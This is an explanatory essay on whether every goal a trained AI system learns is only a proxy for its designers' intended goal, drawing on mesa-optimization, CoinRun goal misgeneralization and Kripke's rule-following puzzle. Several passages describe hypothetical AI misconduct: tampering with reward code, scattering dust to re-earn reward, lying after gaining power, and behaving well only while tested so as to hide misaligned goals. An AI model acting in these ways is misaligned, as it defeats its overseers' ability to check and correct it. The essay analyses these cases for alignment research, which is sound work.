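# Is Every Goal a Trained AI System Learns Only a Proxy?

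## Learned goals, intended goals and the senses of "proxy"

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what their designers intend. This is difficult partly because engineers today mostly train such systems on examples instead of writing out rules of behaviour. They score what the system does, adjust it, and repeat until the scores are good. The examples are finite, so the system will eventually meet situations they did not cover, and good training scores do not determine what it will do in those situations.

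Some people conclude from this that whatever goal a system learns is only a *proxy*, a goal that stands in for the one the designers had in mind and agrees with it in the situations that happened to come up. On this view, "genuine" alignment differs from accidental alignment only in how wide a range of situations the agreement covers. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "proxy" means, and people who write about AI use the word in at least four different senses.

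The answer also depends on what it means for a machine to have a goal. The *intended goal* is what the designers want the system to pursue, including in situations they never sampled. The *learned goal* is harder to define. It can mean the goal that best explains what the trained system does or, in a stricter sense, a goal that the system represents internally and acts on.

### How training changes a network

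Most of the systems in question are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input (a photograph, a sentence, the screen of a video game) into an output (a label, the next word, a press of a button). The calculation depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called *weights*. At the start the weights are more or less random, so the outputs are useless. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred experts wrote for policymakers, when the model makes mistakes, the training algorithm changes the weights to improve its performance. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, calculates which small change in each weight would improve the score, makes all those changes at once, and moves on to the next batch of examples.

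What counts as a mistake depends on the stage of training. Developers first train a large language model to predict enormous amounts of text, then fine-tune it on smaller, chosen datasets, and then apply *reinforcement learning*, in which they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. The rewards may come from people's judgements or, for mathematics and code, from checking the answer automatically.

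In the usual training setup, the network never receives the reward, though the word "reward" leads many people to think it does. The network acts for a while, separate code scores its actions, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring actions more likely. Some experimenters do show an agent its past rewards as an extra input, but the weights change in the same way without it. Similarly, a plant breeder can get tall plants by keeping the tallest seedlings, without the seedlings having any notion of height.

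So nobody installs the goal. The designers' goal shapes the score, the score shapes the weights, and there the designers' influence through training stops. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, put the point in a pair of equations. They call the criterion by which training selects among networks the *base objective*. They then suppose that the trained network is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through possible plans or actions for those that rate highly on some objective represented inside it, and they call this inner objective the *mesa-objective*. With θ for the weights and π_θ for the policy, the network's way of acting, the equations are:

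θ* = arg max over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = arg max over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Training picks the weights whose policy does best by the base objective, while the policy is whatever does best by the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective affects the selection only through the behaviour it produces. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds. If the reward depends on the lamp, and the button is the only way to light it, an agent that maximizes button presses and an agent that maximizes lamplight will press equally often. An observer could infer from the ten-second delay that the rewards come from the lamp, but both agents earn the same reward, so the reward gives no basis for selecting one over the other.

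Developers now write down their intentions at length. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its AI model Claude, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants. The constitution still takes effect through training. Claude uses it to generate training data, including sample conversations, responses that fit the stated values and rankings of possible responses, and Anthropic can train later versions on the results. The company itself asks readers to remember the "gap between intention and reality". Similarly, a user's instruction states a goal, and the system processes it, but what the system then does depends on weights set by earlier training.

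### The CoinRun agent

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple arcade game. The agent works from the pixels on the screen. It starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the round. Software generates a wide variety of levels, so memorizing a few does not help. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

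The reward was correct in that it gave points only for reaching the coin. But in every training level, an agent that headed for the right-hand end would have collected the same 10 points as one that headed for the coin. The trained agent became good at the game, but when the researchers later moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

In Langosco and colleagues' terms, collecting the coin is the *intended objective*, and what the agent appears to optimize is its *behavioral objective*. Their formal test compares two explanations of the agent's movements, one in which it pursues some reward function and one in which it is a device that follows a fixed policy with no aim. If the goal-directed explanation fits better and the agent still earns little reward, its goal has misgeneralized. They don't specify how low the reward must be, as *A Definition of Catastrophic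 Performance* (2026) notes.

### Goals in behaviour and goals inside the machine

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) offers definitions that apply to any learning system. A model's behaviour in some setting is *consistent with a goal* if the model performs the corresponding task well there without further tuning. A goal consistent with the model's behaviour in training is a *train goal*, and one consistent with its behaviour in the test setting is a *test goal*. For the CoinRun agent, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" are both train goals, but only the second is a test goal.

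*Goal misgeneralization* then occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. By their admittedly provisional definition, a model is *capable* of a task if it could be tuned to do the task well with little training compared with learning it from scratch.

The condition about capabilities excludes cases where the agent simply breaks down. In one of their cases, an agent in a three-dimensional world has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training an expert partner shows the way. If the experimenters flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the edge of the map. The agent has failed to generalize, but it is hard to name a goal that its behaviour serves. If they instead replace the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in the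 wrong order, the agent skilfully follows this partner around every obstacle while its reward becomes more and more negative. This behaviour does serve a recognizable goal, which is to follow the partner.

These definitions don't require a goal inside the machine, as Shah and colleagues say explicitly. Their example of Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind, shows why such definitions might be useful. They gave Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating an arithmetic expression with exactly two unknown letters. In each, the computer asks for the missing values and then gives the answer. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked "What's 6?" This behavior can be described as pursuing the goal "ask at least one question, then answer" without assuming that Gopher wants to ask questions.

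The drawback is that behaviour seldom singles out one goal. In the original CoinRun levels, "move right", "go to the wall" and "get the coin" all describe what the agent does, so all three count as train goals under the definition. Hubinger and colleagues remark that even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective of sorts, to behave like a bottle cap, but that objective is uninformative.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives a more demanding definition. A system plans towards *internally-represented goals* if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The paper's example is PlaNet, an agent with separate learned models of its present state, of how states change and of reward. PlaNet considers many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and estimates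 the reward of each predicted path. If its reward model has learned to represent desirable outcomes robustly, one can identify the part of the system that holds the goal. Ngo and colleagues treat how much networks without such separate parts plan in this way as an open question.

The same system can have the intended goal under one of these readings and lack it under the other. Suppose an agent reaches the coin in every level anyone tries. Judged by its behaviour, it has the intended goal. But someone who examined its internals might still find that it tracks, say, a certain patch of yellow pixels that only coins produce in those levels.

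It also matters what the learned goal is measured against. Shah and colleagues treat the goal given by the scoring function as the intended goal. This works in CoinRun, but not when supervisors reward an answer because they hold a false belief. A model can then score well by being convincing while failing to do what the designers intended, even during training. Hubinger and colleagues therefore divide the problem into *outer alignment*, which concerns the gap between the base objective and what the programmers want, and *inner alignment*, which concerns the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. The claim that every learned goal is a proxy is most interesting when applied to inner alignment, because there it is supposed to hold even when every score in training was right.

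Hubinger and colleagues also supply the usual vocabulary for discussing that gap. A mesa-optimizer is *robustly aligned* if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across distributions, meaning in other ranges of situations as well as in training. It is *pseudo-aligned* if the two agree on past training data but not robustly across possible later data. They imagine an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to a blue door, generalizing as its designers hoped, or to the red objects, which would show that it was pseudo-aligned all along.

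Defining "robustly aligned" and "pseudo-aligned" systems does not answer the sceptic, because a definition does not guarantee that anything satisfies it. Someone who believes that every learned goal differs from the intended one somewhere will say that no system is robustly aligned, or that the systems given that name are pseudo-aligned ones whose first failure is a long way off. The distinction between the two kinds is what the sceptic disputes. Hubinger and colleagues also give the sceptic some support when they describe *approximate alignment*, in which a network cannot represent the base objective exactly and comes as close as it can. They grant that such a system is still not perfectly robustly aligned. So either "robustly" allows some error, and one has to say how much, or it excludes many systems that most people would be glad to have.

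### Four things "proxy" can mean

The senses are easier to keep apart with names:

- (a) A **divergent** proxy is a goal that differs from the intended one in some possible situation.
- (b) A **stand-in** is a goal that someone, or some system, pursues as a means to something else or as a sign of it.
- (c) A **selected** goal is one that the system acquired because it scored well in training.
- (d) A **partial** proxy is a goal sensitive to only some of what matters.

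*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the most exact treatment of divergence. It defines a proxy goal as a reward function that induces similar optimal behaviour to the true goal in most training situations and radically different behaviour in some novel ones. It then classifies individual situations, called levels. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy in that level is also optimal for the true goal. It is *distinguishing* by a margin C if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best achievable true return by more than C. If the two goals are reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand wall, a CoinRun level with the coin against that wall is non-distinguishing, while a level with the coin on a side ledge would be distinguishing.

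This definition compares two goals by the behavior that is best under each, not by how they are written, which seems right. Doubling every reward in CoinRun gives a different reward function but leaves the best way to play unchanged, and it would be odd to call the doubled reward a proxy for the original. The definition is also stricter than plain divergence, since it requires a radical difference within a specified set of levels. If "possible" means conceivable, a single bizarre situation that will never arise is enough to make a goal divergent. So whether "every learned goal is divergent" is a serious warning or close to a technicality depends on the range of situations considered.

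In everyday use, a proxy is a stand-in, as when schools care about education but measure test scores. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that maximizes the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. Its designers want sweeping as a means to a clean floor, but the robot pursues sweeping for its own sake and, given the chance, will scatter the dust back and sweep again. Their other robot maximizes the dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors well as long as they are the easiest source of dust, then turns to the soil in a potted plant. For that robot, the clean floor the designers wanted is the stand-in. We therefore have to ask whether a goal is a means for the designers or for the system. A system may pursue exactly the intended goal but only as a means to something else, and comparing that goal with the designers' goal would not reveal this.

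Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses partial proxies and distinguishes three kinds of proxy. A *subset* proxy leaves out some of the features that matter, a *simpler-form* proxy includes them all but combines them more crudely (for instance, by adding them up without their proper weights), and a *correlated* proxy tracks some other feature that tends to accompany the one people care about. Strictly speaking, only the subset proxy is partial, since the correlated one is a sign of the feature and not a part of it. Neth's example of a subset proxy has two features, x and y, perhaps happiness and beauty, neither of which can fall below zero. True value is x + y, and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20. True value is highest, at 6.64, when both features are about 3.32. Now suppose that beauty is hard to measure and one maximizes x alone. Then y drops to zero and x rises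 to about 4.25, which is also the true value. This is worse than starting with both features at 3, for a value of 6, but slightly better than starting with both at 2, for a value of 4. The harm from a partial proxy therefore depends on how strongly one optimizes it and on the starting point.

In the remaining sense, a proxy is a goal that training selected, so every learned goal is a proxy. Hubinger and colleagues describe the mesa-objective as whatever objective training found that produced good performance in the training environment. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* generalizes this idea, arguing that we should expect AI systems to have motivations that lead to behaviour that causes those motivations to be selected. Chance and the learning algorithm's biases also affect which goal emerges, but a goal that led to poor performance in training would not have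 lasted. Calling a learned goal a proxy in this sense adds nothing to saying that the system learned it.

A learned goal can be selected for its score without being divergent. Whether it is divergent depends on what it recommends, and its history does not settle that. Suppose the agent in the maze with red doors learns to seek doors of any colour. Training kept that goal because it scored well, just as it would have kept "go to red things". A programmer might test a thousand small programs on a list of sums and keep one that gets them all right. The programmer chose it for its score, but it may still be a program that adds. A goal can also be divergent without being selected by training, as when an engineer writes a mistaken objective into a planning program by hand.

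A system's training history can still be evidence of which goals it learned. Ngo and colleagues expect systems to be more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward, and *The behavioral selection model* adds that if the reward is flawed, the motivations the developers intended will not be the ones that score best. Both are claims about likelihood, and the second does not apply when the scores were right. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* shows how easily the senses of "proxy" can be confused. It describes systems that pursue "proxies for being selected", which are goals that stand in for selection itself, regardless of what the designers intended.

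It therefore takes a further premise to get from "training picked this goal for its score" to "this goal will differ from the intended one in some case." That premise might be about which goals training tends to find among the many that fit the examples, or about whether finite examples could ever make it true that a system has one of those goals rather than another.

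## The argument that every learned goal is a proxy

The full argument for calling every learned goal a proxy has six steps:

1. Training scores a system's behaviour in finitely many situations.
2. Many incompatible goals fit any finite set of scored situations.
3. What singles out the intended goal from the others that fit lies in the designers' minds.
4. Nothing in the designers' minds reaches the system except through the examples.
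5. So the learned goal only coincides with the intended goal where the examples sampled it.
6. So accidental and genuine alignment differ only in how far the coincidence extends.

"Proxy" here means a divergent proxy. Few people defend all six steps of the argument. Most writers argue for only some of them, and they disagree about what follows from them.

The first step is hard to dispute. Software can generate unlimited new CoinRun levels, but every training run ends after the agent has played a finite number of them.

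### How many goals fit the same examples

In small cases, arithmetic shows that many goals fit the same examples. Suppose a situation consists of ten features, each present or absent, such as a coin, a wall next to it or an enemy nearby. That makes 2^10 = 1,024 possible situations. Suppose the intended goal makes each of them good or bad, and the designers label 900 of them correctly. Each of the other 124 could be labelled good or bad, so 2^124 complete labellings (about 2 × 10^37) agree with the designers' labels, and exactly one of them matches the intended goal in every situation.

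Each further label halves the number of labellings that still fit. After 1,023 labels, two remain, and the last label rules out one of them. In practice, nobody comes close to labelling every possible state, since even a screen of a thousand pixels, each black or white, has about 10^301 of them.

Even a complete table covers only the ten features that somebody chose. Suppose that situations also differ in an eleventh way that never varied while the designers were labelling, such as whether the agent has already played a million levels. The 1,024 labels then cover only half of the 2,048 situations, and 2^1,024 ways of labelling the full set are consistent with those labels.

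Most of these labellings are patternless, and hardly anyone would call them goals. It is more useful to look at a few rivals that someone could describe. Imagine three agents that train on half a million CoinRun levels, all with the coin next to the right-hand wall:

- The coin-seeker heads for the coin.
- The wall-seeker heads for the right-hand wall.
- The millionth-level agent heads for the coin in its first 999,999 levels and for the wall in every level after that.

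All three behave alike in training and earn the same reward. The wall-seeker's goal is an *ordinary rival* to the intended one, a simple goal that fits the examples equally well. The millionth-level agent has a *deviant rival*, a goal that matches the intended one up to an arbitrary point and then differs. Philosophers invented a similar function, "quus", which matches addition only up to a certain point.

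One level with the coin on a side ledge is enough to tell the wall-seeker from the coin-seeker, and designers who think of this possibility can include such levels in training. The agent that switches at its millionth level is much harder to detect. An experimenter could run a million levels and still miss an agent that switches at its two-millionth.

One ordinary rival to the intended goal, getting as much reward as possible, fits every correctly scored example, whatever the task. The two goals differ only where the agent can get reward without achieving the intended goal, for instance by tampering with the scoring code. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, argues that sufficiently advanced agents will probably have to test several models of what leads to reward, because otherwise they would fail at certain tasks. Even an agent that finds the intended interpretation much more plausible than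 the unintended one might have reason to test both, if it loses little by testing and plans far ahead.

Cohen's argument applies to an agent that already cares about whatever leads to reward. An agent that cares only about coins has no reason to find out whether tampering would increase its reward. So the argument makes this rival goal more worrying in advanced systems, but it does not show that training must produce it.

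### Training errors and wrong goals

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses the vocabulary of learning theory to argue for something close to the first four steps. It disputes what it calls the Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the belief that training yields a model that optimizes its stated objective.

They compare the trained model with the best possible one over the whole range of situations it could meet after training. The shortfall has three parts. *Approximation error* arises because a network of limited size cannot represent every function, *estimation error* because the training examples are only a sample, and *optimization error* because the training algorithm does not find the network that fits the sample best. Suppose that a perfect player would never miss the coin. The best network of a given size misses it in 1% of levels, the network that does best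 on the training levels misses it in 3%, and the network that training actually yields misses it in 4%. The total shortfall is then:

4% = 1% (approximation) + 2% (estimation) + 1% (optimization)

Of the three, only estimation error matters for the proxy argument. Maier and colleagues write that far more predictors are consistent with the sample than are optimal over the full range. Their example is a vision model that learned to associate leafy backgrounds with insects and may fail when an insect appears against a different background.

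They conclude that a trained model almost surely fails to satisfy its objective, because all three errors are above zero in practice. Their assumption that no error can be negative is loose. A network whose training stopped early sometimes does better on new situations than the one that fits the sample best, and then the optimization error is negative and offsets some of the estimation error. Still, the total is very unlikely to be exactly zero in any large system.

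But a model can fall short of an objective without pursuing a different one. A coin-seeker that mistimes its jump in one level out of twenty-five misses 4% of the coins but is still pursuing the coin. The wall-seeker might collect every coin in training. Failures are evidence of another goal only if they form a pattern that the other goal explains, as the CoinRun agent's did. So the paper gives good reason to think that every trained system makes mistakes, which is a weaker claim than that every learned goal is a proxy.

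Maier and colleagues also hold that developers cannot in practice express their intentions perfectly in a formal objective. That is an outer alignment problem, and the proxy argument does not depend on it.

They concede that a model generalizes correctly if its inductive bias matches the structure of the world. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning method settle on one rule when others fit the examples equally well. If this bias can supply what the examples leave out, the examples alone don't determine what a system learns.

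### Three readings of the conclusion

The word "only" in the fifth step is ambiguous. It could mean that the examples *guarantee* agreement with the intended goal only in the sampled situations, which follows from the earlier steps. It could also mean that the learned goal *agrees* with the intended goal only in those situations. This does not follow, because the intended goal also fits the examples. One of the 2 × 10^37 labellings is correct in every situation, and the first four steps don't rule out a system learning it.

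A defender of the argument will reply that a system which learned the intended goal would have done so by luck. This is a better version of the argument, but it can mean at least three things:

- Nobody can know which goal the system learned.
- Nothing in training selects the intended goal over its rivals.
- There is no fact about which goal the system learned.

People switch between these claims, but the claim about knowledge conflicts with the claim that there is no fact about which goal a system learned. If there is no such fact, nobody can be ignorant of it, and nobody can correctly say that the learned goal differs from the intended one. So someone who thinks that every learned goal is a divergent proxy cannot defend that view by denying that such a fact exists.

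Each claim also assumes that if the examples do not settle a question, nothing does. That does not follow in general. A receipt for ten dollars does not show whether a customer bought one ten-dollar book or two five-dollar ones. There is still a fact about what the customer bought, something led the customer to buy it, and anyone can find out what it was by looking in the bag.

The claim about knowledge is false of the wall-seeker, because a single level with the coin on a ledge shows that it seeks the wall rather than the coin. The claim applies to the millionth-level agent only if knowledge requires ruling out every hypothesis that fits the evidence so far. By that standard, no engineer knows that a bridge will stand tomorrow, because every inspection so far is also consistent with the bridge collapsing tomorrow. Anyone who thinks engineers do know such things needs a reason to treat AI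 systems differently. One possible reason is that a language model, unlike a bridge, can sometimes detect that it is being inspected.

The claim about selection requires that nothing besides the examples affects which of the fitting goals emerges. But training ends with one set of weights, so when several goals fit the examples, something else must determine which one emerges. The starting weights, the design of the network and the learning algorithm all contribute, and they may make some of these goals far easier to reach than others. They can favour the wrong goal, as they evidently did in CoinRun. A sceptic can still say that nothing selects the intended goal *because* the designers intend it. That may be so, but it is much less alarming. Builders rely on concrete to set even though it does not set because they want it to, and designers could rely on a learning algorithm if they knew that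 it reliably led to the goals they wanted.

Before the researchers moved the coin in CoinRun, the agent's weights already determined that it would generally run past the coin, and this would have been true even if nobody had checked. This fact distinguished the agent from a coin-seeker, but the training scores did not reflect it. Denying that there is any fact about the learned goal requires assuming that such facts consist only of behaviour in the scored situations, and the CoinRun agent is a counterexample to that assumption.

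The weights can also rule out some deviant rivals. An agent that works only from the current screen and keeps no record of earlier levels cannot be the millionth-level agent, because nothing in it varies with the number of levels it has played. An engineer could establish this from the design without running the agent. A sceptic can switch to a deviant rival that depends on the screen, such as "seek the coin unless a certain pattern of pixels appears". The weights still determine what the agent would do, but they may not determine whether an odd reaction to that pattern is part of the agent's goal or a mistake in pursuing it. That problem is older than machine learning and much harder to dismiss.

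### Arvan's proof

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, has published what he calls a proof that nobody can reliably align large language models with human values. The proof appeared in the journal *AI & Society*. Arvan (2025) sets out its main steps for a general audience in a Scientific American article, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*.

He starts from the scale of ChatGPT, which by his figures appears to have around 100 billion simulated neurons and 1.75 trillion weights, and into which people can type anything they can think of. He infers that it could learn an effectively infinite number of functions, meaning complete rules for turning inputs into outputs. To be sure of its alignment, researchers would have to know how it would behave in every future condition. Whether they test the model's behaviour or examine its internal workings, their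 evidence comes from a tiny subset of those conditions. For instance, no language model has ever had power over humanity, so no test has shown how one would use it.

Arvan then compares the function "tell humans the truth" with one under which the system tells the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and lies from then on to achieve its goals. Everything the model does before that date fits both functions. Since there are infinitely many such functions, he concludes that "we can never know" whether a model has learned a misaligned interpretation of its goals until it misbehaves. His journal paper draws the stronger conclusion that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, however much evidence researchers collect.

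This is a claim about what we can know. It assumes that the model has learned a particular function, so it doesn't support the idea that there is no fact of the matter about which one it learned. It also doesn't show that the model's goal is a divergent proxy, since the honest function fits the data too.

Some of the argument's weak points are easy to repair. Arvan describes the possible prompts as uncountably many, but a language model reads a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of prompts is finite. It is still far too large to test them all, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000 different prompts of a thousand tokens each. The date in the example has also passed without any AI system taking power over humanity. That rules out the function in the example, but a function with a date in 2027 can replace it.

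The step from counting to probability is weaker. It assumes that training is about equally likely to produce any of the functions that fit. In the example with ten features, a labelling drawn at random from the 2 × 10^37 that fit would on average get 62 of the 124 unlabelled situations right, no better than a coin toss, and would have less than a one in 10^21 chance of getting at least 112 right. Trained networks do far better than this on new cases. For example, the CoinRun agent still got through levels well after the researchers moved the coin. So training does not select at random from the functions that fit. It may still tend to select bad goals, but counting the alternatives can't show this. That requires studying how training works.

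Because there are infinitely many functions, counting them does not give the proportion that produce lies. For every function that starts producing lies on some future date, there is another that still gives honest answers and only adds remarks about the weather from that date, so there are infinitely many harmless functions too.

Arvan's positive proposal has a similar problem. He thinks that people can get adequately aligned behaviour from AI systems only in the way they get it from one another, through police, military and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. Deterrence works only on something whose response to threats is predictable. But the evidence also fits a system that will respond to threats until a certain date and then ignore them, so if the proof rules out relying on tests, it also rules out relying on deterrence. Arvan could answer that deterrence only has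 to work well enough. That seems right, but then tests might also work well enough.

Arvan makes a better argument in the same article, one that does not depend on strange functions. He notes that language models can tell when someone is testing them and give answers they predict will satisfy the experimenters, and that a system with misaligned goals does best by hiding them. "Behave well while someone is checking" is a simple, ordinary rival, and it fits the training examples because a person or program scores every one of them. This is a specific reason to be wary of good test results from capable models. Researchers can also investigate this rival, unlike the deviant ones, for example by making their tests harder to recognize.

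### The dispute over the word "misgeneralization"

What happened in CoinRun is usually called goal misgeneralization. Some people think this name is misleading, including Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. His *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023) describes two AI systems that both behave in training as if they wanted to make people happy, telling jokes, buying flowers and listening to people's troubles.

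The system in his first story cares about something it would call happiness, but its concept differs from ours in extreme cases. Once it is powerful enough, it locks each person in a heavily defended cell and pumps them full of opiates. The system in the other story never had happiness as a goal. Its pleasant behaviour came from a balance of other drives, such as desires for energy and memory, and greater capability upsets that balance. For example, a household robot might get electricity and memory upgrades from its owners whenever they are pleased with it. It would tell jokes because that is its best source of both, and would stop once it could build its own power station.

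Soares thinks "misgeneralization" describes both systems badly, especially the mixture of drives. He compares that mixture to primates that became clever enough to invent condoms. Evolution had selected their ancestors for *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly their success in passing on their genes, directly and through relatives. But the primates were never aiming at fitness, so they did not wrongly extend a concept of it to a new situation.

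Soares separates the two cases because they call for different remedies. For the system with the wrong concept, designers have to make its concept match theirs even at the extremes. For the system with many drives, they first have to get it to care about one thing in particular. A commenter on the post doubts that the two cases are sharply distinct, arguing that what counts as one clean goal depends on the concepts used to describe it. The commenter has a point, since one can always invent a single word for whatever a mixture of drives adds up to. But Soares's distinction might help someone repair the robot, which the invented word would not do.

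The fifth step of the proxy argument assumes that the system has a single learned goal to compare with the intended one. If a system has only a mixture of drives, one can still compare its behaviour with the behaviour the designers wanted, but there may be no internal goal that is a proxy for theirs.

Soares agrees that a smarter system would know what people mean by happiness, and says that GPT-4 could already explain why drugging isolated people does not count as happiness. He does not accept this as a reply to his argument, because he thinks the difficulty is making the system pursue that concept. If he is right, a system could know the intended goal and still pursue a different one. A designer who refuted the fourth step by getting the right concept into the system would therefore still have to show that training selects that concept as the goal.

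In the comments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends the usual term. He takes "generalization" as a neutral name for what happens when a system is rewarded in some situations and then acts in others, and "mis-" as expressing the programmer's point of view. A commenter named Joe replies that the word suggests some natural correct generalization, which he thinks leads to muddled thinking. He tentatively offers "malgeneralization" for an outcome that people merely dislike. Byrnes answers that when software doesn't do what an ordinary programmer wants, she says it did the wrong thing, meaning wrong by her specification or by the idea in her head. Joe grants that the usage is not entirely wrong if the word is understood like "misbehave" rather than "misfire", though he still finds it unhelpful. He also worries that people might take the "mal-" in his own suggestion to mean malicious.

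The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Byrnes's programmer has the standard of correctness in her head or in her specification, which is close to the third step of the proxy argument. Joe's complaint is that the usual word hides this. Neither position implies that agreement with the standard is accidental. Whether a sorting program puts names in the order its programmer wanted depends on what she wanted, but when the order matches, it is usually not by coincidence.

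One of the researchers on the CoinRun paper raises a different objection to Soares. If the designers reward a system for making people happy and it does so with opiates, the system does well on the training objective. He would therefore call this a misspecified reward and keep "goal misgeneralization" for the system with a mixture of drives. This assumes that the reward function would give the opiate cells a high score, although nobody ever scored such a situation. He concedes that it is "generally sketchy" to extend a reward function beyond the training distribution. Another commenter gives the example of predicting the next word of a human-written text, an objective that can't be extended to situations where there is no such text.

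In CoinRun, it is easy to extend the reward function to new situations, because the code rewards touching the coin wherever it is. When the scores come from human judgement, there may be no such code. To tell whether a system has departed from its reward function in a new situation, researchers must first work out what its judges would have decided there, and the judges' past verdicts are also a finite set of examples.

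## Whether finite examples can fix any rule

The people who judge an AI system's behaviour also learned what their words mean from finitely many examples. In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke published a puzzle about this kind of learning, which he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. If the puzzle is sound, finite examples are a problem for people as well as machines, and the problem is more basic than not knowing which goal a machine has learned.

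### Plus and quus

Suppose that Anna has never added a number of 57 or more. (The limit could be much higher, but everyone has one, since nobody has added infinitely many numbers.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5. The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but denies that Anna has ever meant addition by "plus". Perhaps she meant *quus*:

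x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum Anna has ever done fits both functions. Kripke's sceptic admits that the suggestion is wild, but argues that if it is false, some fact about Anna must make it false, and asks what that fact is.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic grants Anna a perfect memory and access to every relevant fact about her own mind and behaviour. If Anna still can't point to a fact that singles out addition, the sceptic concludes that there isn't one, not that she has too little evidence to find it.

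Anna might answer that she learned a procedure. To add two numbers, she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. But she has also used the word "count" only a finite number of times. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which agrees with counting in all the cases she has met and gives 5 for the new one. The sceptic can reinterpret any further rule she cites to explain what she meant by "count" in the same way.

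If nothing made it true last year that Anna meant addition, nothing makes it true now, and the same goes for every word anyone uses. Kripke rejected the conclusion that nobody means anything as "insane and intolerable". It also undermines itself, since it would leave the sceptic's own words without meaning. But it is hard to say where the argument goes wrong. Kripke says an answer must pick out addition over all its rivals and show why Anna *ought* to say 125, not just predict that she will.

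### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman had published a similar puzzle some decades earlier. He invented the word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Suppose that t is next New Year's Day. Every emerald examined so far is green, so every one is also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first implies that the emeralds people first examine next year will be green, while the second implies that they will be blue.

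Goodman asks which prediction the evidence supports, while Kripke asks what someone meant. Kripke explained the difference using grass, an example Ian Hacking discusses in *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of "Grue"* (1993). Grass has been grue up to now, and Goodman asks why we should not predict that it will stay grue. Kripke asks how we know that "green" did not mean grue all along, in which case the word would now apply to the sky and not to grass.

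Both questions arise for a trained agent. An engineer who has watched the agent play a million levels faces Goodman's problem when she wants to know what it will do in the next million. Arvan's function, which changes at a set date, has the same form as grue.

Kripke's problem would remain even if the engineer had a table of what the agent would do in every possible level. If the agent heads for the coin unless a certain pattern of pixels appears, the table does not show whether the exception is part of its goal or a fault in pursuing it.

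Kowalenko argues in *The Putnam-Goodman-Kripke Paradox* that the two puzzles have a common source and need a common solution. He traces both to Hilary Putnam's argument that one can systematically reassign what words refer to without changing which sentences are true. Even if Kowalenko is right, the two questions are worth keeping separate for AI, because a goal can be definite and still hard to predict.

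### Answers to the sceptic

One answer is that Anna means addition because she is disposed to give the sum when asked. This covers even questions that nobody has asked yet. But some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she isn't disposed to give any answer about those. Kripke's sceptic therefore redefines the rival function to match addition for all numbers small enough for Anna to have any disposition to add them, and to give 5 for the rest.

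Anna's mistakes cause another difficulty. If she regularly forgets to carry, she will say that 19 + 19 is 28. Most people would say that she means addition and got the sum wrong. But if she means whatever function matches the answers she is disposed to give, then she means a function other than addition, and 28 is the correct answer.

Simon Blackburn answers the problem of very long numbers by comparing Anna's ability to add with the fragility of a glass. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before anyone could get it there. Similarly, Anna would give the sum of two enormous numbers if she could carry on as she does with small ones. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could break on Alpha Centauri without changing at all, whereas Anna might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen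 at chess, but nobody thinks this gives her the potential to be world champion.

Jared Warren tries to deal with the mistakes by considering only normal conditions, in which Anna is sober, rested and clear-headed, and asking which answers she tends towards as she does more and more sums. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Anna might mean something like quus and give the wrong answer, 125, even in these conditions. To exclude this, Warren would have to add that she means addition, which is what he set out to explain. The objection seems demanding, because we have to take seriously a woman who means quus, has a clear head, and says 125 every time without ever noticing a mistake. But if such a woman is possible, no list of dispositions will answer the sceptic.

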